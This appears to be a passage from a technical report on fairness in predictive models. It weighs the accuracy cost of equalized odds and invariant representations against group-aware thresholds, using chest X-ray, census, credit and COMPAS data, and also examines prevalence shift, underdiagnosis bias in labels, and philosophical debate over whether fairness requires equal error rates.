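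A model can also narrow the gap in error rates by predicting the same outcome for nearly everyone. On Adult, the marginally aligned model's error-rate gap falls from 40 points at the Youden threshold to 6 at the 50% threshold. Parikh and colleagues attribute this to the model predicting very few high earners at the higher threshold. Its accuracy at that threshold is 78%, barely better than predicting a low income for everybody.

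### Are the losses smaller than they should be?

As a check, this report applies the normal-feature calculation used earlier for the hospital to the paper's base rates. The calculation assumes that the groups are the same size and differ only in prevalence, that the feature has the AUROC measured for the class-conditional model, and that the unconstrained model makes full use of group membership. The expected losses below are original to this report and leave out Communities & Crime, where training did not close the gap.

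| Task | AUROC loss, expected | AUROC loss, measured | Accuracy loss, expected | Accuracy loss, measured at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.2 points | not reported |
| Edema | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.3 points | not reported |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.4 points | 0 points |
| Adult | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.7 points | 2 points |
| COMPAS | 0.06 | 0.02 | 4.1 points | 3 points |
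| Dutch census | 0.03 | 0.01 | 2.9 points | 2 points |

The X-ray losses are small mainly because the base rates are only 8 to 10 points apart, so full separation should add only a few mistakes per thousand patients. The measured AUROC matches this prediction more closely than the data can support, since results varied by about 0.004 between training runs. The model with the weakest alignment had the lowest AUROC of the three class-conditional settings on both tasks, which suggests that adding the flow may have lowered AUROC as much as making the groups alike did. The X-ray results are a poor guide for doctors who face a prevalence gap as wide as the hospital's.

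On the Dutch census, Taiwanese credit and COMPAS, the measured AUROC loss is well below the expected one because the unconstrained models had adjusted their predicted risks for group only partly or not at all, so alignment removed little that they were using. The unconstrained Dutch model had an error-rate gap of only 5 points. If it had been given a column for sex, the measured loss from separation would have been larger. On Adult, where the features largely reveal sex, the measured loss is close to the expected one.

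The measured loss of accuracy may also be too low because the encodings were not fully invariant. This hardly matters to a hospital that uses only the X-ray scores, which very nearly satisfied separation, but the loss remains uncertain for a data owner who needs the whole encoding to be invariant. In the exploratory runs on edema, the learned encodings that passed the probe audit had AUROCs 0.02 to 0.09 below the unconstrained model's. Those runs used other methods, one training run each and the original prevalences, so some of the loss may come from the methods rather than the invariance requirement.

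### Constraining the score instead of the encoding

A hospital that needs only a separated score might hope to pay less by aligning the score and leaving the encoding alone. Parikh and colleagues tried this on the Dutch census:

| What the training aligned | AUROC | Error-rate gap, points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.896 | 5.5 |
| Encoding, overall | 0.707 | 31.3 |
| Score, overall | 0.813 | 25.8 |
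| Encoding, within each outcome | 0.888 | 2.8 |
| Score, within each outcome | 0.881 | 2.4 |
| Average score, within each outcome, weak penalty | 0.896 | 5.1 |
| Average score, within each outcome, strong penalty | 0.883 | 8.1 |

Aligning only the score, rather than the whole representation, recovers more than half of the AUROC lost to marginal invariance but none of the AUROC lost to class-conditional invariance. In the class-conditional case, aligning the whole representation even gives a slightly higher AUROC. This would be impossible if both methods were exact and optimal, so differences of 0.01 are weak evidence that one method is better.

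Matching only the average scores gave the worst trade-off in the table. The strong penalty lowered AUROC about as much as achieving separation did, yet the error-rate gap grew, because two groups can have the same average score and very different shares of people above the threshold.

### How to read AUROC

AUROC suits a tool that only ranks people, for example to decide which patients a nurse should call first. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* gives this as the reason for its popularity in clinical prediction, but notes that a model can rank patients well overall and still serve some groups badly. AUROC also has a weakness as a measure of how much separation reduces accuracy, and this is easiest to see by splitting AUROC according to which groups the two patients being compared come from.

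*An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* uses such a split, called xAUC. It compares sick people in one group with healthy people in the others. For the hospital with base rates of 10% and 50% and one normal feature, the chances of ranking a sick person above a healthy one are:

| Sick person from | Healthy person from | Share of all pairs | Group-aware model | Separated model |
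|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either group | The same group | 40% | 92% | 92% |
| Group 2 | Group 1 | 54% | 99% | 92% |
| Group 1 | Group 2 | 6% | 74% | 92% |
| Whole population | Whole population | 100% | 94.5% | 92.1% |

A group-aware model does better than the separated model in the common case, where the sick person belongs to the group with more disease, and worse in the rare case, where the sick person belongs to the group with less. If a clinic has one appointment left and must choose between a sick patient from group 1 and a healthy patient from group 2, using the separated model is much more likely to lead to the correct choice. Such choices carry only 6% of the weight in the overall figure.

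The table also shows that a model with equal AUROCs across groups can still treat them unequally. Both models have an AUROC of 92% within each group, but the group-aware model's error rates differ greatly between groups at a common threshold.

AUROC also ignores the size of the predicted risks. A model that halved every risk would keep the same AUROC but mislead doctors who relied on its predictions. This is why the aligned X-ray models could lose 0.005 of AUROC or less while their predicted risks became too high for women and too low for men. Average precision, which depends on how many of the highest-scored patients are sick, fell by 0.010 on both tasks, which is about twice the fall in AUROC but still small.

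### Clinical models that got worse in every group

The clinical evidence looks much less favourable. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* used three collections of American health records, with about 26,000, 199,000 and 8 million patients. It predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay and readmission within 30 days, and compared patients by age, sex, and race and ethnicity where the records allowed it. For each of 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute, it trained neural networks with increasingly heavy penalties on differences between groups' scores. Some penalties compared patients with the same outcome, which pushes the score towards separation, and others compared all patients.

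With few exceptions, raising the weight on the penalties that compared people with the same outcome made predictions steadily worse within every group, as measured by AUROC, average precision and log loss.

A difference in prevalence can't explain the fall in AUROC, because adjusting for a group's base rate never changes the order of patients within it. The base rates were also close in some of these tasks. In the Stanford records, for example, readmission ranged only from 4.4% to 5.8% across racial and ethnic groups. Differences in predictability are a more likely explanation. Without a penalty, AUROC for readmission was 0.80 in the group where the model did best and 0.66 among black patients. A separated score must have the same ROC curve in every group, so its accuracy in the other groups has to fall to the level of the group that is hardest to predict.

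But levelling down doesn't require any loss for the worst-served group, and that group usually lost too, which suggests that the training itself was a cause. The researchers acknowledge that adding a penalty to the loss function may exaggerate the trade-off compared with methods that treat fairness as a hard constraint. When the models predicted readmission, the strongest penalty on differences between the sexes among readmitted patients left those differences larger than before. The study is good evidence that this way of imposing separation harms clinical models, but weaker evidence about how much performance must be given up under any method.

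In one case, a penalty for demographic parity raised AUROC for readmission among black patients from 0.66 to 0.69 instead of lowering it. The test set contained only about 45 black patients who were readmitted, so the improvement could easily be chance.

In the later statin study by Pfohl and colleagues, fairness objectives typically gave no group more net benefit. Pfohl and colleagues describe three ways in which a fairness constraint can reduce a model's value: it can move the threshold away from the one that suits the treatment, distort the predicted risks so that the same threshold means something different, or make the model fit the data less well. A hospital can correct distorted risks by recalibrating the model, but recalibration can't fix a poor fit.

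Few recent studies separate these effects. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) reports that its method lost about 1% of accuracy on Adult while greatly reducing the gap in selection rates. On COMPAS, the method tied for the smallest error-rate gap, and its accuracy was within 0.003 of the highest. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) covers eight domains and defines accuracy loss as baseline accuracy minus constrained accuracy. Both measures are averages over everyone. In the hospital example with a small group 2, an average loss of 1 point concealed an increase of almost 9 points in that group's error rate.

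### What a decisive test would measure

A hospital has to choose between an invariant encoding and an accurate model with a separate threshold for each group. A useful experiment would therefore compare at least four models on the same patients: one that uses group membership, one that doesn't, the group-aware model with thresholds that equalise error rates, and a class-conditionally invariant one. Cruz and Hardt made a similar comparison on tabular data and found that adjusted thresholds matched or beat every fairness method, but the learned representations they tested were designed for marginal invariance. Parikh and colleagues tested class-conditional invariance but did not include adjusted thresholds.

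If the groups differ only in prevalence, the last two models should make the same number of mistakes, and the invariant one should have the higher log loss. Any extra mistakes by the invariant model would come from working through the encoding.

The test should report the number of missed cases and needless referrals in each group, at a threshold set beforehand from the harms of each kind of mistake. Those counts would show whether one group did better or the other only did worse. The test should also report log loss and net benefit by group. Pfohl and colleagues define a version of net benefit that corrects the threshold for miscalibration. Reporting both versions for each group would show how much of a loss the hospital could recover by recalibrating.

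A poor result could still be due to bad training rather than the constraint, so the experiment needs an estimate of the best possible performance. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) includes an "oracle" that adjusts the decisions using the test data. No hospital could do this in practice, but it shows how much accuracy is achievable under the constraint.

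*Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor, 2024) estimates the best trade-off any encoding can achieve, without training an encoder. The method replaces each person's features with an estimate of their risk, divides the range of risks into a small number of values, and searches for the best encoding of those values. It works for log loss as well as accuracy. It constrains marginal invariance, so the search would need to change for the class-conditional case. The first step would still apply, because the proportion of sick people is the same among all people in a group who have the same true risk, so distinguishing between them doesn't improve the trade-off.

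The experiment also needs many patients and a task with a wide gap in prevalence between groups. If two models disagree on 5% of the 12,551 patients in the edema test set, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points. That is nearly as large as the 0.3 points by which separation should reduce accuracy on that task. With base rates of 10% and 50%, the expected drop is 2.4 points, and the same number of patients would be more than enough to detect it.

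## Changing prevalence and biased labels

Most of the accuracy losses reported so far were measured on people like those in the model's training data. But a hospital may use a model for years while base rates change. The recorded base rates may also have been wrong from the start, for example because doctors missed more cases in one group. In either situation, the model that looks most accurate on the training population may not make the fewest mistakes on patients.

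### What survives a change in prevalence

Suppose the prevalence in group 1 doubles from 10% to 20%, but sick people's X-rays look as they did before, and so do healthy people's. Write P for the old population and Q for the new one. The assumption is that Q(X | Y, A) = P(X | Y, A), while the base rates Q(Y | A) may differ from P(Y | A). The encoder g is fixed and Z = g(X), so for any set B of representations,

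Q(Z ∈ B | Y = y, A = a) = P(Z ∈ B | Y = y, A = a).

If the right-hand side is the same for both groups, so is the left-hand side, and class-conditional invariance still holds. Marginal invariance generally fails because the share of sick people in each group has changed.

The equation holds whether or not Z is invariant. With any fixed rule, each group keeps its old TPR and FPR, and Asiaee and Aryan prove that this also holds for rules with a separate threshold for each group. A hospital that equalised error rates with two thresholds therefore keeps them equal, as long as it changes neither the score nor the thresholds. If a model's error rates were unequal, the gap also stays the same. This stability is therefore a reason to prefer separation to demographic parity, but not to prefer an invariant representation to adjusted thresholds.

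On simulated data, Asiaee and Aryan found that the gap in error rates stayed at about 3 percentage points however far prevalence moved, while the gap in selection rates grew from near zero to over 20 points. They also proved that an informative decision can select both groups at equal rates before and after a shift only if the groups' prevalences change in one particular ratio. If the decision is equally informative in both groups, their prevalences must change by the same number of points.

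Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on populations whose base rates were increasingly unequal. The class-conditional model's error-rate gap fell from 5 points to 3, while its gap in selection rates rose from 1 point to 32 and its calibration got worse. These results agree with the theory, but it predicts a stable error-rate gap for any fixed model, so they are not evidence that alignment made the model more stable.

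The guarantee fails if cases begin to look different. If earlier visits raised the share of group 1's sick people with clear X-rays from 20% to 35%, the group's TPR would fall from 80% to 65%. New diagnostic criteria that fit one group better are therefore a doubtful example of a pure prevalence shift, though Parikh and colleagues give them as one. New criteria usually change which patients count as sick, and the added patients may well look different from the rest.

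The assumption that error rates stay the same when prevalence changes also fails when the features cause the outcome. Suppose people with high blood pressure have a 30% chance of a heart attack within ten years, everyone else has a 5% chance, and a clinic flags everyone with high blood pressure. In a group where 20% have high blood pressure, 10% will have a heart attack. The clinic flags 60% of those who will have one (the TPR) and 15.6% of those who won't (the FPR). If the share with high blood pressure rises to 60%, the base rate doubles to 20%, the TPR rises to 90% and the FPR rises to 52.5%, although the predicted risks of 30% and 5% are still correct. For scores that predict future events, such as heart attacks or loan defaults, nobody should assume that error rates will stay the same when prevalence changes.

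### A group-aware model with outdated base rates

A group-aware model learns its training population's base rates, so it can go wrong when those rates change. In the example with one normal feature and two groups of equal size, the model's best cut-offs were 1.10 in group 1 and 0 in group 2, and the best common cut-off was 0.42. The table gives the mean error after prevalence changes, both if the hospital keeps these cut-offs and if it updates the group-aware ones.

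| Base rates in use, group 1 / group 2 | Old group-aware cut-offs | Common cut-off | Updated group-aware cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 50% (as in training) | 11.4% | 13.9% | 11.4% |
| 20% / 40% | 14.0% | 13.9% | 13.3% |
| 30% / 30% | 16.6% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| 50% / 10% | 21.9% | 13.9% | 11.4% |

The common cut-off beats the outdated group-aware model once the gap in base rates has shrunk from 40 points to about 21. The common cut-off's error stays at 13.9% only because the overall prevalence is 30% in every row. If the base rates rose to 20% and 60%, its error would be 15.9%, still higher than the outdated group-aware model's 14.0%.

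Updating the group-aware model is at least as good as the common cut-off in every row, and Asiaee and Aryan show how to do it without waiting for new diagnoses. If TPR and FPR haven't changed, a group's referral rate s reveals its prevalence:

π = (s − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the original screening example, the TPR was 80%, the FPR was 10% and the hospital referred 17% of group 1. If it now refers 24%, the estimated prevalence is (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 20%. The hospital then adds logit 0.2 − logit 0.1, or 0.81, to the log-odds of everyone in group 1. Asiaee and Aryan compared two standard ways of estimating prevalence and found nearly identical results with at least 500 unlabelled people per group.

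This requires a record of each patient's group, and it can mislead if something else has changed. A new scanner that raised the FPR in group 1 from 10% to about 18% would also produce a referral rate of 24%, with no increase in disease.

A hospital that equalises error rates with two risk thresholds also has to move each threshold when it updates the risks, by the same amount in log-odds as the scores it applies to. Otherwise the hospital will refer different patients and the error rates will no longer be equal.

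### Separation as protection against shifts

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, argue for separation purely on grounds of predictive performance. In their setting, the label causes the features, as when pneumonia changes a chest X-ray. Sex also affects the image. Sex and pneumonia are correlated in the data, but neither causes the other. They assume that pneumonia affects the image only through features, X*, that don't depend on sex and that a model could in principle isolate. They acknowledge that this doesn't always hold. For example, heart conditions look very different on children's and adults' electrocardiograms.

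They call a predictor risk-invariant if its average loss is the same in every population that differs only in how the groups are divided among sick people and among healthy people. The overall prevalence stays fixed. Write ℓ_ay for the average loss among members of group a with outcome y. The overall loss is

Σ_y P(Y = y) × [P(A = 1 | Y = y) × ℓ_1y + P(A = 2 | Y = y) × ℓ_2y].

Under separation, ℓ_1y = ℓ_2y, so the bracket equals this shared value regardless of the division between the groups, and the overall loss can't change. This is why the common cut-off's error was constant in the table.

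Risk invariance by itself is a weak property, since a model that gives everyone a risk of 30% has it. Makar and D'Amour prove that the best risk-invariant predictor is the probability of disease given X*, and that it satisfies separation. A developer who wants the lowest loss that stays constant across these populations therefore gives up nothing by also requiring separation. The developer does give up accuracy on the training population, as Makar and D'Amour acknowledge. Their argument is strong when the correlation comes from data collection. It is weaker when a difference in prevalence has a stable biological cause, because the hospital would lose accuracy to protect against a shift that is unlikely to happen.

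Their experiment used 21,232 chest X-ray studies of patients who had either pneumonia or no abnormal finding. They removed healthy women from the training data until 30% of patients had pneumonia, 90% of the patients with pneumonia were women, and 90% of the healthy patients were men. The base rates were therefore about 79% for women and 5% for men. They tested each model on six populations in which the share of women among patients with pneumonia and the share of men among healthy patients ranged from 10% to 95%.

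An ordinary network had the highest AUROC on patients like those in training, but its AUROC fell quickly as the link between sex and pneumonia weakened or reversed. Penalising the MMD between men's and women's encodings within each outcome reduced the network's dependence on sex but did not eliminate it. A third method, which weights patients so that sex and pneumonia are unrelated and then penalises the overall MMD, produced the most stable model. Its AUROC was lower than the other two models' on the training population but higher on the populations least like the training population.

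The penalty within each outcome probably suffered from small samples, since a batch of 64 contained on average only two men with pneumonia. Makar and D'Amour found that this penalty's MMD on training data poorly predicted its MMD on new patients, and they suggest trying the weighted method when the training and validation values differ a lot. However, the weighted method counted a man with pneumonia about 17 times as heavily as a woman with pneumonia, and large weights make training unstable. Like the single adversary, it can also miss gaps that run in opposite directions among sick and healthy people.

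*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason to measure invariance only on new patients. It proves that in some high-dimensional linear problems, no method that classifies all its training data correctly by a clear margin can be relied on to learn an invariant model, although a method that tolerates some training errors can.

An unrecorded factor can also undermine the method. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) trained models to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with perceived gender as the group. A penalty for violating separation cut the error-rate gap from 24 points to 0.1, but average accuracy for the worst-performing combination of gender and hair colour fell from 31% to 15%. Results varied widely between training runs. They suspect that another attribute influenced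 both the label and the image, in which case separation from gender alone doesn't make a model robust.

### Why invariance can't help on an unchanged population

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove that an invariant representation can't improve predictions when training and test data come from the same distribution. They divide the input into features caused by the disease and features caused by group membership. They call a fair representation effective if it removes group information that an ordinary model would have kept, and harmless if it loses nothing useful for predicting the label in the test population.

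A well-trained ordinary model keeps group features only if they help to predict the label. The representation can therefore be both effective and harmless only if group features were useful in training but are useless in the test population, so the two populations must differ.

Their proof concerns marginal invariance, but a similar argument works for class-conditional invariance. If the true risk of disease given the image doesn't satisfy separation, no score computed from a class-conditionally invariant representation can equal it, so the representation must lose some predictive information. If the true risk does satisfy separation, the best score satisfies it without a constraint. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a constraint might still help when there is little training data, by preventing the model from fitting noise.

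They then did 660 training runs on five collections of medical images, covering chest X-rays, skin lesions and the back of the eye. To create a shift, they removed half of one group's positive cases from the training data, blurred those images, or relabelled them as negative, and then tested on unaltered data. Without a shift, adversarial training for invariance lowered accuracy or left it about the same in both groups. With a shift, it helped the altered group only when the images were blurred and the group was easy to recognise from the image. It helped little when cases were missing or mislabelled, and where the group was hard to recognise, it made both groups' predictions substantially worse. A class-conditional adversary produced the same pattern.

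These results seem to conflict with those of Makar and D'Amour, but the sizes of the shifts partly explain the difference. In the normal example with a true prevalence of 30%, removing half of one group's positive cases would raise a group-aware model's error in that group by only 1.1 points. Even a perfect method could recover little, and adversarial training can easily add more error than that. Makar and D'Amour trained with base rates of 79% and 5%, so the shift could raise their ordinary model's error far more. The evidence therefore supports training for separation when the training data contain a very strong association that the developer expects to disappear, but offers little support for it when shifts are moderate.

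### When the recorded difference is an error

A gap in recorded prevalence may exist only because doctors underdiagnose one group. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows that a fairness constraint can then make a model more accurate at predicting the true outcomes, as opposed to the recorded ones.

They assume that the best possible rule would refer the same share of both groups, with the same error rate in each and with its errors spread evenly over the people it refers and the people it doesn't. The true base rates are then equal. Someone has recorded some sick members of the disadvantaged group as healthy, choosing them at random. In this example, the other group has 2,000 people, the disadvantaged group has 1,000, the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, and 60% of the disadvantaged group's sick people have the wrong label:

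| | Other group | Disadvantaged group, true | Disadvantaged group, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule refers: sick / healthy | 900 / 100 | 450 / 50 | 180 / 320 |
| Best rule doesn't refer: sick / healthy | 100 / 900 | 50 / 450 | 20 / 480 |

Ordinary training on the recorded labels would refer nobody in the disadvantaged group, because even among the people the best rule refers in that group, the recorded healthy outnumber the recorded sick by 320 to 180. If the developer requires equal TPRs on the recorded labels, the best rule meets the requirement, because its TPR is 900 of 1,000 in one group and 180 of 200 in the other. Under this requirement, a rule that refers nobody in the disadvantaged group would also have to find no sick people in the other group, and would make 1,200 mistakes by the recorded labels, compared with 540 for the best rule.

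Blum and Stangl prove that the best rule beats every other rule with equal TPRs if

(1 − r) × (1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η) × (1 − 2ν) − η] > 0,

where r is the disadvantaged group's share of the data, η is the best rule's error rate and ν is the share of sick people with the wrong label. In the example the left-hand side is 0.44. If the disadvantaged group makes up at most a third of the data and η is below a quarter, the condition holds for any ν below 1.

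The result doesn't extend to equalized odds. Measured against the recorded labels, the best rule has an FPR of 40% in the disadvantaged group and 10% in the other, because many of the disadvantaged people it seems to refer by mistake are really sick. Full separation and class-conditional invariance would both exclude this rule. Equalized odds does work in the model if the missing cases are absent from the data instead of labelled healthy, because the people recorded as healthy are then really healthy.

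*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) points out that error rates on biased data are linear combinations of the true ones. For example, the recorded FPR is 40% because, of the 800 people recorded as healthy, three eighths are actually sick and have a 90% chance of referral, while five eighths are healthy and have a 10% chance. An auditor who knew the share of wrong labels could use this relationship to calculate the true FPR.

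A developer who knows how the data became biased may not need a constraint. In the example, counting each recorded case in the disadvantaged group four times raises its recorded prevalence to the other group's 50%. Among the people the best rule refers, the weighted counts are then 720 sick and 320 healthy, so ordinary training finds that rule. Blum and Stangl show that this reweighting can fail when cases are both mislabelled and missing at different rates, whereas requiring equal TPRs still works under their conditions.

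### How a biased label can conceal the harm

Doctors are more likely to miss patients with faint or unusual signs, and a model trained on their diagnoses will miss those patients too. Suppose that in each of two groups, 200 of every 1,000 people are sick. Doctors record every case in group 2, but in group 1 they record only the 100 obvious cases and label the other 100 healthy.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
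|---|---|---|
| Recorded as sick, referred | 80 of 100 | 160 of 200 |
| Recorded as healthy but sick, referred | 10 of 100 | none recorded this way |
| Healthy, referred | 80 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| TPR by recorded labels | 80% | 80% |
| FPR by recorded labels | 10% | 10% |
| True TPR | 45% | 80% |

The model satisfies equalized odds exactly when measured against the recorded labels, but it misses 110 of the 200 people who are actually sick in group 1 and 40 of the 200 in group 2. No audit that uses the recorded labels can detect this difference, however many patients it includes.

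Training for separation could prevent the model from improving. If the model learned to refer 80 of the 100 patients whom doctors had missed, its true TPR would be 80% in both groups. But its recorded FPR in group 1 would rise to 160 of 900, or 18%, compared with 10% in group 2. A penalty on unequal error rates would push the model to stop referring some of these patients.

### Telling the cases apart

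A developer should first ask whether the outcome already existed when someone measured the features. An X-ray shows a disease the patient already has, so cases could plausibly look the same after prevalence changes. A ten-year risk score predicts a future outcome, so the developer needs to find out why the base rate changed.

Unlabelled data can also help test whether only prevalence has changed, because every threshold should then give the same estimate of prevalence. In the example with three kinds of X-ray, suppose the hospital refers doubtful and abnormal X-rays and now refers 24% of group 1, which implies that prevalence has doubled to 20%. If it has, 11.6% of the group's X-rays should be abnormal. If only 6.8% are, as before, a threshold that refers only abnormal X-rays implies that prevalence is still 10%. The more likely explanation is then that something, perhaps a new scanner, has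 made more healthy people's X-rays look doubtful. Agreement between thresholds doesn't prove that only prevalence changed, so the hospital should still compare each group's TPR and FPR with the old values once it has enough new diagnoses.

Checking the labels takes more work. The hospital can draw a random sample of people recorded as healthy in each group and give them a better test, or have specialists review their records without knowing the original diagnosis. In the last example, a sample of 200 from each group would include about 22 sick people in group 1 and none in group 2.

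The hospital should then check how often the model referred the missed cases that the hospital has found. If it referred them about as often as recorded cases, the labels may be wrong at random. Equal TPRs or reweighting could then help, provided the true base rates are also similar. If the model referred only 2 of the 22, as the example implies, the missed cases differ from recorded ones in the features the model uses, and the hospital needs better labels before it imposes any constraint that depends on them.

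## Is equality of error rates worth its cost?

Even with accurate labels and stable base rates, a hospital might want equal error rates because it thinks unequal ones are unfair. In the example with one normally distributed feature, the hospital's most accurate rule refers healthy members of group 2 about nine times as often as healthy members of group 1. Equalising the error rates would close this gap but increase the total number of mistakes in each group. Since the COMPAS dispute, philosophers and lawyers have argued over whether fairness requires equal error rates, and much of their disagreement is about which people a decision-maker should treat alike.

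### Equal chances for people with the same outcome

Healthy patients in group 2 can complain that they have a 16% chance of a needless referral, while healthy patients in group 1 have a 2% chance. The difference seems arbitrary because none of these patients has the disease. Sick patients in group 1 can complain too, because the rule misses 54% of them but only 16% of sick patients in group 2.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari build a theory on this kind of complaint in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*. They hold that a decision rule is unfair if it gives different prospects to people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes. If only the disease can justify a referral, the theory requires equalized odds.

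*Fair equality of chances*, a poster about the theory, shows that the theory leads to sufficiency instead of separation if the decision justifies the difference between people and the true outcome is the benefit. For example, a university might think that all the students it admits should have the same chance of graduating, whatever their group. The theory therefore leaves open what justifies treating two people differently. Nobody at the hospital knows who has the disease when deciding on referrals, so a doctor may well answer that the patient's risk justifies the difference.

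### How one threshold produces unequal error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) defend the doctor's answer in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. If the predicted risks are right, a fraction 1 − r of the people with risk r won't have the outcome, so in any group

FPR = sum of (1 − r) over the people flagged / sum of (1 − r) over everyone.

The FPR therefore depends on both the threshold and how risk is spread across the whole group. The clinic in the earlier heart-attack example flagged everyone with high blood pressure. If 20% of one group and 60% of another have it, the clinic's FPR is 15.6% in the first and 52.5% in the second, although it treats people with the same blood pressure alike. On this view, a gap in error rates is poor evidence of discrimination. In the talk abstract *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel argues that it is often better to treat people with similar risks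 similarly.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also argues that a higher error rate in one group does not by itself give its members grounds to complain of unfairness. Suppose a teacher grades papers from two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 Bs in section 2, of which 4 are wrong, so 80% of the Bs are correct in both sections. But a student who deserves an A has a 10% chance of getting a B in section 1 and a 40% chance in section 2. Long argues that a student with a wrong B in section 2 has no reason to wish to be in section 1, because the teacher would have graded the paper the same way there. The student can therefore complain about the mistake but not about unfairness to section 2.

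This works only if the papers that deserve an A look weaker in section 2. If they look the same in both sections, a teacher who ignores the section will mistakenly give them Bs at the same rate in both. To produce Long's numbers in that case, the teacher would have to grade section 2 more harshly, and the student would then have good reason to prefer section 1.

The hospital is like this harsher teacher when only prevalence differs. Of the 79 healthy people it refers per 1,000 members of group 2, 70 would not have been referred with the same X-ray if they had belonged to group 1. Long could reply that these 70 people had a higher risk than members of group 1 with the same X-rays. He also treats which features a predictor may use as a separate question from error rates. But in this example the hospital can't answer the two questions separately, because using group as evidence makes the error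 rates unequal.

The two sides are therefore relying on different ideas of who is alike:

| People who count as alike | Rule that treats them alike |
|---|---|
| Those with the same features, such as the same X-ray | One cut-off on the evidence |
| Those with the same risk | One threshold on calibrated risk |
| Those with the same true outcome | Equal error rates |

Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument for a single risk threshold is very convincing when the same features carry the same risk in both groups, as with blood pressure. One cut-off on the evidence is then also one threshold on risk, and the clinic could equalise its error rates only by treating patients with the same blood pressure differently. The argument is less convincing for the X-rays, where the disease looks the same in both groups. There, one cut-off on the evidence gives equal error rates, and a single risk threshold would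 treat patients with the same image differently because the base rates differ.

A uniform threshold can also hide neglect. Suppose half of each group would repay a loan, and a bank lends to anyone it rates at least 60% likely to repay. It checks incomes in one group but collects no information about the other, so it rates everyone in the second group 50% likely to repay and refuses them all, including the half who would repay. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but comparing error rates would reveal the problem. Goel accepts that calibration "provides little guarantee that decisions are equitable", and Long agrees that a calibrated procedure can still be unfair if it is needlessly inaccurate.

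### Coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, attacks separation with a case in which base rates are equal. Everyone gets a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and a random process sends each person to room A or room B. The predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

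| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, by chance of heads | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| FNR | 10% | 40% |
| Average score among people whose coin lands heads | 69% | 52% |

No predictor could do better, and this one does not use the rooms in its predictions. Yet its scores and decisions both violate separation, and Hedden shows that it fails ten of the eleven statistical criteria he considers, all except calibration within groups. He concludes that none of those ten is necessary for fairness, though violating one may still be evidence that something else is unfair.

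In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply written with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. A coin's label describes that particular coin, whereas a prediction about a person usually comes from data about other, similar people. They think this difference matters morally, so a criterion that is unnecessary for coins could still be necessary for people.

The random assignment also makes Hedden's case look fairer than most real ones. Beforehand, everyone has the same chance of ending up in room B, where the coins are harder to predict. In real life, the evidence about members of one group can be poor all their lives. Hedden acknowledges that race and gender, unlike rooms, influence people's features and have been the basis of oppression, but points out that a single fair case that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion isn't necessary for fairness. That is correct, but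 it leaves open whether separation matters for social groups.

A defender of equalized odds can also restate it so that the coin example no longer violates it. The restated version requires that people who are equally qualified for some treatment at the time of the decision face the same objective chance of a wrong decision. Before the toss, nobody is a heads person. The only relevant fact about each person is the bias of their coin, and the predictor sorts people perfectly by that bias.

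This version explains why error rates might matter more for some groups than for others. Disadvantage tends to produce misleading evidence about qualified people. A defendant who would never reoffend may look risky after years without steady work, while an equally harmless defendant from a richer family does not. If fairness requires equal chances for these two, it depends partly on facts the court can't see.

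Equalized odds suits diagnosis better than forecasting. A patient already has or lacks the disease when the hospital takes the X-ray, so an auditor can compare error rates among people with the same diagnosis. But whether a defendant will reoffend may not be settled at the time of the hearing. If it isn't, an auditor would need to compare defendants with the same underlying risk. Courts don't record that risk, and later arrests are a poor substitute for it.

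Calibration has critics too. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that nobody thinks a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfair, and that there is little apparent reason to treat algorithms differently. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* raises the possibility that neither calibration nor equal error rates defines fairness. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, describe one case in which miscalibration between groups is unfair and another in which it isn't. A score that is calibrated for men and for women can also still be too high for older women.

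Equalized odds also conflicts with a weaker requirement than calibration, which is that differences between groups' average scores match the differences between their base rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that the two are compatible only in trivial cases. This is because the earlier proof from average scores still works when every group's average is wrong by the same amount.

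In a variant closer to the hospital's problem, Hedden's coins have no labels, but everyone knows that those in room A land heads 10% of the time and those in room B 30%. The only calibrated predictor now bases its scores on the room. Hedden isn't sure that fairness requires both calibration and ignoring group membership, and would rather drop the second requirement. The original case can't support this choice, because its predictor didn't need to use the rooms.

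### What to believe and what to do

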